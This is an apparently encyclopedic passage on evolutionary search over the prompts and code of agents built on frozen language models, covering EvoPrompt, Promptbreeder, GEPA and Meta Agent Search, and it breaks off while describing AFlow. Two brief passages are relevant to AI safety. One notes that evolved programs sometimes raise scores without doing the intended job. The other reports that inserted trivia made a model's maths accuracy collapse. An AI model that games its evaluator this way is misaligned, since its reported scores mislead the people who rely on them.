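# Evolutionary Search over Agent Prompts and Code with Frozen Foundation Models

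## The evolutionary loop and what stays frozen

Evolutionary search over agent prompts and code improves an AI system without retraining its model. A computer program makes altered copies of the text that surrounds the model, tests each copy on a set of tasks, keeps some of them and makes further copies from those. The text may be a one-sentence instruction or a whole Python repository. The general approach comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that develops programs and designs through variation and selection, but using a language model to write the variations is new.

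### Weights and scaffold

A language model takes in text and returns text. Its response depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. An agent is a language model wrapped in ordinary software that sends it a task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns their output until the model gives an answer. To fix a bug, an agent might search the files, open one, change a line, run the tests, see a failure and change the line again.

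Each agent covered here combines a foundation model, which is a large pretrained model that serves many purposes, with a scaffold, which is everything else in the agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a model with parameters θ and a scaffold Σ made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". The survey sorts methods of improvement by whether they change θ or Σ. Retraining changes θ, which is slow but consolidates what the system has learned. Editing Σ is faster and easier to undo, since restoring an old file restores the old agent. The systems covered here edit only Σ. Their weights are frozen, meaning θ does not change during the search.

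Scaffolds can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites results in which GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

### One turn of the loop

The search begins with a variant, one version of the prompt, scaffold or program being improved. A person usually writes this first variant and keeps it simple. Each turn then goes as follows.

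1. The search program picks a parent from the archive, the stored collection of variants. At the start the archive may hold only one.
2. It sends the parent's text to a language model and requests a changed version. This request, together with the code around it, is the mutation operator, and the changed version is the child.
3. An evaluator, which is a program or a test set, runs the child and gives it a score.
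4. A selection rule stores the child in the archive or discards it.
5. The search returns to the first step and stops when the budget runs out.

A child inherits its parent's prompt or code as text and differs only where the model edited it. A chain of such edits forms a lineage. Every model call starts from the same weights with no trace of earlier calls, so a lesson from generation 3 can affect generation 30 only if it was written down, and deleting the archive would return the search to its starting point.

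The system can still change because a model's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If r(x) is the reward an agent earns on task x, the score of a scaffold is the average

J(Σ) = (1/n) · [r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(xₙ)],

where each r depends on both θ and Σ. Holding θ fixed leaves J free to rise or fall with Σ, and the loop is a search for a text with a high J.

Variation has several sources. Models normally pick each next word by weighted chance, so the same request can produce different edits on different occasions. Different parents lead to different children, and so do differently worded requests. Often the most useful material is a record of what went wrong. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, give the editing model the complete log of the previous agent's run: every prompt, response, tool call and extracted answer. A generation in their system has three phases,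 execution, analysis and improvement, which they write as

A(g+1) = F(A(g), τ(g), E(g), U).

Here A(g) is the scaffold at generation g, τ(g) is the log, E(g) is the scores and errors, U is the task description, and F is the editing agent. A meta agent writes or edits other agents, and the task agent attempts the problems.

### A generation worked by hand

In an invented example, a search program starts with 20 arithmetic word problems and the seed prompt "Solve the problem and give the number." With this prompt, the model solves problems 1 to 12, a score of 12 out of 20. The program then asks a model for two edited versions of the prompt.

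Child A's prompt is "Write one equation, solve it and give the number." It solves problems 1 to 8, no longer solves 9 to 12, and newly solves 18, 19 and 20, which are about rates of work and need an equation, so its score is 11. Child B's prompt is "Work through the problem step by step, then give the number." It solves problems 1 to 15, for a score of 15. No candidate solves problem 16 or 17.

Which variants survive depends on the selection rule.

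| Selection rule | Variants kept |
|---|---|
| Keep the best one | B |
| Keep the best two | B and the seed |
| Drop a variant only if another solves all of its problems and more | A and B |
| Keep all, and draw parents in proportion to score | A, B and the seed |

The third rule drops the seed, which scored 12, but keeps child A, which scored only 11, because B solves everything the seed solves, while A solves three problems that B does not. The fourth rule picks the next parent at random, with probability 15/38 (about 39%) for B, 32% for the seed and 29% for A.

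The difference shows up in the next generation, when a model that sees both children might write "Work step by step, and write an equation where the problem involves a rate." If this combined the strengths of both, it would solve 18 problems. A search that kept only B could still come up with equations, but it would have discarded its only example of them. Keeping A also has a drawback, because some later edits will start from a weaker prompt. Most of the model calls go to scoring; this generation used two to write the children and 40 to test them.

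A score of 15 on these 20 problems also overstates how good B is, by an unknown amount, because the search chose it for doing well on these same problems. A fair measurement needs held-out tasks that did not guide the search.

### Informed edits and random ones

Genetic programming, the older practice of evolving computer programs, usually edits programs at random. A typical operator replaces a piece of the program with a randomly generated one. Most such changes break something, and a single edit is very unlikely to make a repair that needs several coordinated changes. If a random edit had a one in a hundred chance of repairing a given fault, and the repairs were independent, it would repair five faults at once about once in ten billion tries.

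*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random mutation operator with a small language model of 300 million parameters. The model was trained on code changes from GitHub, each paired with the programmer's note on the change. To mutate a program, the researchers gave the model the code and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function." They compared the model with random mutation on a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in the function, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and measured how often a single edit fixed them all. The model sometimes fixed all five, while random mutation never did in 100,000 trials.

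That test somewhat understates what random mutation can do, because a real search can fix one bug, keep the gain and go on to the next if the evaluator gives partial credit. But it does show that the model can make several sensible changes that belong together at once. The system was not fully frozen, because Lehman and colleagues also retrained their mutation model on successful edits, which greatly improved the search. Later systems mostly skip this retraining and rely on stronger models that follow written instructions.

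Informed edits have their own weakness, which is repetition. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. They counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, which are program structures with details such as "left" or "right" blanked out. Random mutation produced about 143 skeletons per chain. The median model-written chain produced about 10, and 87% of these chains produced fewer than 20.

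The wording of the request mattered a great deal. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 skeletons on average, close to the random operator, while asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Some of that difference comes from the model following instructions, but Gurkan and colleagues also found that prompts with nearly the same meaning could produce very different results. Results also varied widely between models. One chain from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached 225 skeletons, while one from Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first. A loop therefore cannot rely on the model alone for variety and must get the rest from the selection rule, the archive and the failure logs. The result does not show that random mutation is the better operator, because the language was tiny and nobody measured the quality of the programs.

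### How far text can carry a fixed model

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) is a fairly clean test of what scaffold edits can do, because the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, both played the games and rewrote its own scaffold. The games were text-based and ranged from moderate to very hard. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, 33.0 on Crafter, 25.0 on TextWorld and 15.0 on MiniHack, but did not rise on NLE, the hardest. According to Zhou, the method is limited by whether the score carries enough information to tell a better edit from a worse one, and by whether the model is capable of the task. The model played with step-by-step reasoning off and rewrote the scaffold with it on, so part of the improvement may be reasoning done once, in advance, and stored as code.

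Hebbar and colleagues hit a similar ceiling on LawBench, where an agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and picks the correct charge from 191. Scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% and then stalled. Training the weights from that point raised it to 70.1%. By then the scaffold had become a conventional text classifier, fitted to character sequences in the case descriptions. Only the foundation model is frozen, so evolved code can still fit a small statistical model of its own. The editor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the task agent was built on gpt-oss-120b, so the scaffold could also carry over knowledge that the task agent's model lacked, which Zhou's design rules out.

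### Three things that can evolve

The loop is the same whatever text it works on, but the text can play three quite different roles.

Evolving a prompt is the simplest case, as in the worked example. The evolved prompt is given directly to the model that solves the tasks, and it can still be run after any edit, even if it performs poorly.

The second is an agent's scaffold, which contains tools, workflow and program code as well as prompts. An edit can add a better file editor or a rule for retrying failed commands, but it can also make the agent crash on startup. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that edited their own code.

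The third is a program that is itself the answer to a problem. In an early example, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that each listed the masses and springs of a two-dimensional walking machine, and scored each program by how far its machine travelled in a simulator. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the idea to algorithms. Here the language model only edits the program, and the finished program runs without it.

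The meaning of a good score depends on what the evolved text is for. A prompt or scaffold is useful only if it works on tasks the search never saw, so evaluating it requires held-out tasks. A program that solves one fixed problem, such as making a robot walk, may not need this test. Its score is then only as reliable as the evaluator, and evolved programs have sometimes raised their scores without doing the intended job.

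### Two benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks, each based on a real bug report or feature request that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. In one task, the web framework Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break, and the fix was to change the end of a search pattern. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it edits the files without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and they check that the issue is gone. Others passed both before and after, and they check that the edit has broken nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI assembled the set with 93 professional developers, who judged that all but 45 of the tasks would take a person less than an hour. *What skills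 does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar repositories.

Polyglot has 225 difficult exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, taken from Exercism, a website for learning to program. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model fills in the supplied files and unit tests check the result. If the tests fail, the model sees the errors and gets a second attempt, and the usual score counts exercises solved on either attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the model the test results, so their figures are not comparable with the public leaderboard.

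Scores from 2025 on both benchmarks are now out of date. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that their search had raised an agent from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% and 88% on the same benchmarks for a new model with no evolved scaffold. On 1 September 2026, the top entry in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, in a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. In the same table, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

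Some of the rise in scores comes from models remembering the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could also reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. The top model's score of 97% means it failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones, which is hard to explain without some exposure to the solutions. The 2025 results are still useful for comparing the first and last agents of a single search that used the same model throughout.

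## Evolving prompts: Promptbreeder, EvoPrompt and GEPA

Systems that evolve only prompts differ mainly in how they pick parents and in what the editing model sees when it writes a child.

### EvoPrompt: two textbook algorithms

Random edits garble a sentence as easily as they break a program. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the classical algorithms for choosing parents and survivors but has GPT-3.5 write the new prompts. The search runs for ten rounds with a population (an archive of fixed size) of ten prompts, some written by people and some by a model.

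In the genetic-algorithm version, the program draws two parents in proportion to score. It then asks the model to cross the parents, which means combining parts of both, and to mutate the result. Take two invented parents for sorting film reviews:

- "Read the review and label it positive or negative."
- "Label the review positive or negative in one word."

Crossover could produce "Read the review and label it positive or negative in one word." Mutation might turn that into "Read the whole review, then answer positive or negative in one word." Each round adds ten children, and the program keeps the best ten of the resulting twenty prompts.

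The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for optimizing vectors of numbers. It takes two random vectors b and c, scales their difference and adds it to a third: y = a + F(b − c). It then mixes y with an existing solution and keeps the mixture if it beats that solution. Sentences can't be subtracted like vectors, so Guo and colleagues wrote a verbal counterpart of each step. Each prompt in the population is used in turn as the base prompt, and the model does the following.

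1. It finds where two other prompts, drawn at random, differ.
2. It rewrites only the differing parts.
3. It works the rewritten parts into the best prompt found so far.
4. It crosses the result with the base prompt.

If the two random prompts are the parents above, the model doesn't change the parts they share ("label", "positive or negative"). It might rewrite "read the review" as "read the review twice", and "in one word" as "with no explanation". If the best prompt so far is "Decide whether the critic liked the film", step 3 could give "Decide whether the critic liked the film, with no explanation."

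The idea is that wording shared by surviving prompts probably helps and should stay. The experiments give this some support. On Subj, a dataset of sentences to classify as subjective or objective, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 69.87% when the model could rewrite the shared wording too.

Guo and colleagues tested the evolved prompts on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and on GPT-3.5. Alpaca's accuracy over seven classification datasets averaged 69.7% with standard human-written instructions, 73.7% with prompts from APE (an earlier method that samples many prompts and keeps the best), 76.2% with the genetic algorithm and 77.1% with differential evolution. The paper prints slightly higher averages for the human-written instructions and APE, but these do not match the individual scores beside them. The gains varied widely across datasets. Accuracy on Subj rose from 49.75%, no better than chance,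 to 75.55%, while accuracy on one sentiment dataset started at 93.68% and rose about a point.

On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, differential evolution beat the stock phrase "Let's think step by step" by 3.5 points on average and by up to 25 on a single task. Those figures come from one run each, and Guo and colleagues used 50 test-set examples to guide each search. If the final scores include those examples, the gains are somewhat inflated.

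Some of the winning prompts contain instructions unrelated to the task. The best prompt for sorting questions by topic raised accuracy from 50.60% to 68.00%, yet it asks for answers that non-native English speakers can understand. For a task about humorous misspellings of film titles and band names, the winner was "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." The editing model received parent prompts but no wrong answers, so nothing in its input showed what a better prompt should contain. All the information about the task came from selection, which takes many model calls. A search with ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 scoring examples requires 20,100 calls for one classification task.

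### Promptbreeder: evolving the edit request

EvoPrompt uses the same editing request throughout a run. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves the request too. It evolves bundles called units of evolution. Each unit normally holds two task prompts, which the model applies in sequence, the first to draw out the working and the second to draw out the final answer. The unit also holds a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for changing the task prompts. In some experiments it includes a few worked solutions that led to correct answers earlier in the run.

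The search needs only a short description of the problem, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." The program joins this description to a random mutation prompt ("Make a variant of the prompt.") and a random "thinking style" ("Let's think step by step"), and the model's continuation becomes a task prompt. The program repeats this until it has 50 units.

Selection works by binary tournament. The program draws two units, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A mediocre unit can survive for a while if it is paired with worse ones, so a single strong prompt takes over more slowly than it would if the program always copied the best unit. In each generation the program pairs off the whole population, and a run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

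Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in five classes, and the program picks among them at random.

| Class | How the new text arises |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model gets the problem description alone, or a mutation prompt followed by the parent |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of the population's prompts, or of past winners in one lineage |
| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation prompt, and the program applies it at once |
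| Lamarckian mutation | The model sees correct workings and guesses the instruction that led to them |
| Crossover and shuffling | The program copies in a task prompt from another unit, or swaps the worked solutions |

When Promptbreeder listed prompts from worst to best, the model tended to produce near copies of the last entry. Fernando and colleagues kept that order but told the model that the list ran from best to worst, and the new prompts became more varied.

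Hypermutation is the step that mutates the mutation prompt. Write P for a task prompt, M for a mutation prompt and + for joining two texts. An ordinary mutation is

P′ = LLM(M + P).

Hypermutation first applies the same operation one level up,

M′ = LLM(H + M),

where H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program then uses the new request straight away, so that P′ = LLM(M′ + P). In an invented case, M might be "Make a variant of the prompt" and M′ "Rewrite the prompt so that it names the quantity to find". M′ never gets a score of its own. It survives if its unit wins tournaments, so a useless mutation prompt can ride along with a strong task prompt, and a good one can disappear after one unlucky child.

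Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder's self-reference is limited. The search finds new ways to mutate prompts but not to evaluate them, so it relies on an external scoring rule throughout. The order in which the model applies the prompts is also fixed. Hyperagents, a later system, extends the idea of editing the improvement method from prompts to code.

The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the evolved prompt scored 83.9%, compared with 60.5% for a careful hand-written planning prompt, 77.9% for APE's prompt, and 80.2% for the best prompt from OPRO, another search method that uses a language model. On multiple-choice algebra problems, the evolved prompt scored 62.2% and the planning prompt 39.4%. On hate speech detection, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction.

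These comparisons favour Promptbreeder because it searched separately for each dataset, while the planning prompt was the same for every dataset and the APE prompt came from earlier work on two of the maths sets. Much of the gap may therefore come from tuning the prompt to the task, whatever the method. Fernando and colleagues also removed the self-referential steps one at a time. Nearly every removal hurt performance, but the most valuable step was the initial rewriting of the problem description, which happens before any evolution.

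The prompt that scored 83.9% on GSM8K was "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. A winning pair of prompts for addition and subtraction problems included "You know what's cool? A million dollars." Such prompts probably exploit quirks of one model, and a person could learn nothing about arithmetic from them. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca are long out of date, so the 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

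### GEPA: showing the editor what went wrong

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the editing model a record of what went wrong, as Hebbar and colleagues did with their logs. The record covers the reasoning, searches, tool outputs and any messages the evaluator produced while scoring, such as a compiler error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues described the method in *GEPA* in July 2025, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

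GEPA works on systems with one or more prompts. A system that answers questions from Wikipedia might have one prompt for summarizing the documents it has found, one for writing the next search query and one for writing the final answer. Each turn of GEPA's search goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent by the Pareto rule explained below and selects one of its prompts, taking them in rotation.
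2. It runs the parent on three training tasks. The evaluator returns a score and written feedback, for example which relevant documents the search missed.
3. A model reads the prompt, the record of the run and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this reflection.
4. The program runs the child on the same three tasks and drops it if the score has not improved.
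5. A child that passes goes through the whole validation set and joins the pool.

The reflection request asks for strategies that worked and for facts about the task that the model might not have next time. One seed prompt for the Wikipedia system asked only for a search query, given the question and a first summary. The evolved version is more than a page long and includes advice that a person could have written and can check. It says that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and it tells the model to look for the missing one. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the query should name the region.

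### The Pareto front

GEPA extends the problem-by-problem selection rule from the arithmetic example to partial scores on the validation set. This table shows invented scores, from 0 to 1, for four candidates on five examples.

| Candidate | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
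| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The program first lists every candidate that has the top score, alone or tied, on at least one example. A has the top score on examples 1, 2, 3 and 5, tying with C on examples 1 and 5, and B has the top score on example 4. The seed is dropped because it doesn't have the top score on any example.

Next the program removes dominated candidates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A dominates C, so the program removes C, even though C has the second-best average. The remaining candidates, A and B, form the Pareto front. The program then picks the next parent at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to the number of examples it leads, which gives A an 80% chance and B 20%.

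GEPA uses this front only to choose parents. At the end, it returns the candidate with the best average score, which is A in this example. Because the front is built from scores on single examples, it can also include candidates that got one answer right by luck, which is part of the wider problem of noisy scores.

The Pareto rule accounted for about half of GEPA's gain in one experiment. Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks and changed only how GEPA picked parents. The average score rose by 6.05 points when GEPA always picked the best candidate, by 5.11 when it kept the best four, and by 12.44 when it used the Pareto rule.

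GEPA can also merge two candidates if the system has more than one prompt. EvoPrompt's crossover asks a model to blend two texts, whereas GEPA's merge copies whole prompts without having a model write new text. Suppose two lineages share an ancestor, and one has improved the summary prompt while the other has improved the query prompt. The merged child takes the improved prompt from each. GEPA attempts a merge only if both candidates score at least as well as the ancestor and neither descends from the other. If both lineages have changed the same prompt, the child takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate.

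### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The title of the GEPA paper says that reflective prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning. The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. The table gives held-out scores in percent.

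| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from an outside model) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
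| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average with about a sixth as many rollouts, meaning runs of the system on one task. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA's searches used 3,936 on average. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench, where it led GRPO by less than 3 points.

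The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. GEPA received feedback on which documents a search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO was also trained on relatively few rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands, so a one-point gain on HotpotQA after 24,000 suggests that training had barely started rather than that GRPO had reached its limit. The GRPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full training was tried on only one task, a shorter version of HoVer, and the gap was similar. So GEPA is the better choice when rollouts are scarce and the evaluator can return feedback that explains its scores. It is still unknown whether GEPA would beat a long, well-tuned training run.

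GRPO won on AIME by 6 points, which is nine answers out of 150, since the test has 30 problems and each was attempted five times. The direction of the result still makes sense, because an instruction can tell a model to search for the region instead of the parish, but it helps less when the model cannot find the proof.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the average over the same six tasks rose from 53.03% to 65.22%, and to 66.36% with merging. The prompt optimizer MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached 58.67%, and TextGrad, which uses written feedback as GEPA does, reached 59.14%. Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini on three of the four tasks where it could apply. It helped Qwen3 8B on only one and lowered its IFBench score by 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the weaker Qwen3 8B results to the timing of the merges,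 since they used the same merge settings for both models.

The GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. Again, most of the rollouts went to scoring prompts. In the Qwen3 8B experiments, finding the best prompts took only 79 to 737 training rollouts.

### What prompt evolution adds to current models

Tests from 2026 mostly find smaller gains, and often none. The broadest, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), compares six prompt optimizers on eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the final test. Every search started from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions.

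Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. SIMBA, which adds rules and worked examples to the prompt, produced the largest gain, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite by 7.57 points, from 26.30% to 33.87%. GEPA raised the same model by only 0.71 points. GEPA had the highest median gain of the six optimizers, but that median was small, and GEPA's average effect on a model ranged from −0.24 to +2.03 points. No optimizer improved on the one-sentence prompt for GPT-5.6 Luna.

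Reasoning length may partly explain which models improved. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which wrote about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move, did not improve significantly with any optimizer, while all four models that improved answered almost immediately. A model that already works through the position at length may benefit less from a reminder to check forcing moves first. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini also answered briefly and did not improve significantly, so eight models are too few to confirm this explanation.

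How much GEPA helps depends on the task as well as the model. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two open models that reason before they answer. On 250 held-out MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA found no prompt better than the starting one for Qwen, and its new prompt for DeepSeek did not improve accuracy.

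In the original paper, GEPA made its largest gains on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for its documents, and the evolved prompt gave instructions for searching. Giummarra and colleagues instead supplied ten paragraphs with each question, including the two that held the answer, so those instructions were of no use.

Some of the gain on MATH-500 comes from formatting. The evaluator checks for a final answer in a particular notation and can mark a correct solution wrong without it. Giummarra and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's improvement came mainly from turning work it could already do into complete, readable answers. Qwen also got more of the mathematics right.

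Formatting errors can change scores substantially. In a side experiment, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking prompt additions that would lower the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A prompt that fixes this kind of fault produces a large gain without making the model any better at mathematics.

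Gains also depend on how weak the starting prompt is. In a pilot, Giummarra and colleagues started from a carefully written prompt, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt, a similar method that edits a longer instruction document, found a better one. They then switched to one-line prompts to leave room for improvement. Lesort and colleagues also chose a minimal starting prompt, so their results do not show whether a search beats a person who writes the prompt carefully.

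Other results are mixed. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 91.67% to 100% on algebra questions and from 88.89% to 94.44% on graduate-level science questions. *p1* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that GEPA performed about as well as the unoptimized model on a varied set of reasoning problems. On IFBench, which tests exact instruction following, GEPA did better than the rival method. That fits the view that a prompt helps most when the model can do the task but lacks information about exactly what the evaluator requires.

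A search can fail even with a strong model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes three GEPA runs with Claude Opus 4.8 that differed only in their random seed. Two reached a perfect validation score within 114 calls, and the third reached only 0.55 after 554 calls. With Fable 5 the search never started, because the provider's safety filter blocked the reflection requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

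*HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether a cheap model with an evolved prompt could replace an expensive one at spotting false citations. GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on held-out citations, but Haiku still did worse than frontier models, even though they used the default prompt that GEPA had started from.

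## Searching over agent designs with a fixed designer

A prompt search changes only the agent's prompts, so it cannot add a tool that runs code or a step that compares several separate answers. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed searching over whole agents instead, each written as a Python program. Python can express any workflow a person could design, and language models have been trained on a lot of Python code.

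### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search, an algorithm in which one meta agent writes all the other agents. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles calls to the model, so the meta agent only has to write one function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer.

1. The archive starts with five or seven standard designs. They include chain-of-thought (the model reasons before it answers), self-refine (it criticizes and revises its answer) and debate between several copies of the model.
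2. The meta agent reads the whole archive, with scores, and writes its reasoning, a name and the code for a new agent. The prompt asks for "interestingly new" designs.
3. The meta agent checks its proposal twice. It first compares the design with the archive and looks for mistakes, then goes through a list of common coding errors.
4. The program runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
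5. The agent and its score join the archive.

This archive never drops a design, and the program never picks a parent. The meta agent can borrow from anything it has read.

### One discovered agent

Hu and colleagues tried the method on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They used easy puzzles with grids no larger than five by five. Agents had to write the rule as code, which they could test on the example pairs. The best agent, which the meta agent named "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", works like this:

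1. It asks for five separate programs and drops any that fail on every example.
2. For each remaining program, one model call comments as a human reviewer might, and three more comment as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. It combines the comments with the test results and asks for a rewrite, three times over.
4. It shows the three programs that solve the most examples to a final call, which writes the answer.

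A single puzzle can take 41 model calls, while chain-of-thought takes one. The agent's method of drafting several answers, refining them and combining the best appeared in iteration 3 of the search, varied feedback in iteration 5, the experts in iteration 11 and the human-like reviewer in iteration 12. According to Hu and colleagues, the feedback ideas did not score well at first, but later designs built on them.

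The winning code also contains what looks like a bug. To remove repetition from the comments, it splits them into words and puts the words in a Python set, which discards duplicates but also loses the order. The model that rewrites the program therefore receives the comments as jumbled words. The bug got through both self-checks, and the agent still came first. Its score may come more from the five drafts and the tests than from the panel of experts.

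### What the search gained in 2024

GPT-4o designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The table gives held-out scores after 30 iterations. OPRO, a prompt search method that was also a baseline for Promptbreeder, changes only the prompt's wording.

| Task | Best hand-made design | OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Same, with an empty starting archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
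| MGSM (school maths in several languages, %) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects, %) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, %) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on MMLU and GPQA are about as large as the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that many of those questions required knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked and no workflow can supply. On ARC, the best agent was correct in 41 of 300 attempts (13.7%), and the best hand-made design in 24 of 300 (8.0%). Hu and colleagues picked their top ARC agents by test score, so that gap is probably somewhat too large.

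The search seems to vary a lot from run to run. On MGSM it scored 14 points higher without any starting designs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to broader exploration, though it could equally be luck. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports much smaller gains from running the same kind of search three times per dataset with the same pair of models. Compared with the best starting design, the average held-out score rose by 7.1 points on DROP, 3.4 on MMLU and 2.8 on MGSM, and fell by 0.3 on GPQA.

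One run, including evaluation, cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the other tasks, mostly for scoring the agents.

### AFlow: a tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also searches over code but gives the designer more structure. It treats a workflow as a graph in which each node is one model call, with its prompt and settings. The edges are Python code that passes results from one call to the next and can include loops and conditions. AFlow fixes the model, the output format and the temperature (how random the output is), so the search can change only the prompts and the connecting code.

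It also supplies operators, which are ready-made pieces of workflow. Ensemble picks the most consistent of several answers, Review and Revise criticizes an answer and corrects it, Programmer writes Python and runs it, and Test runs a program on sample tests and repairs the program if it fails. Custom is a plain model call with any prompt the designer writes.

AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search instead of a population. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs, grows a tree of moves and spends more effort on promising branches. In AFlow's tree, each node is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit. A round has four steps.

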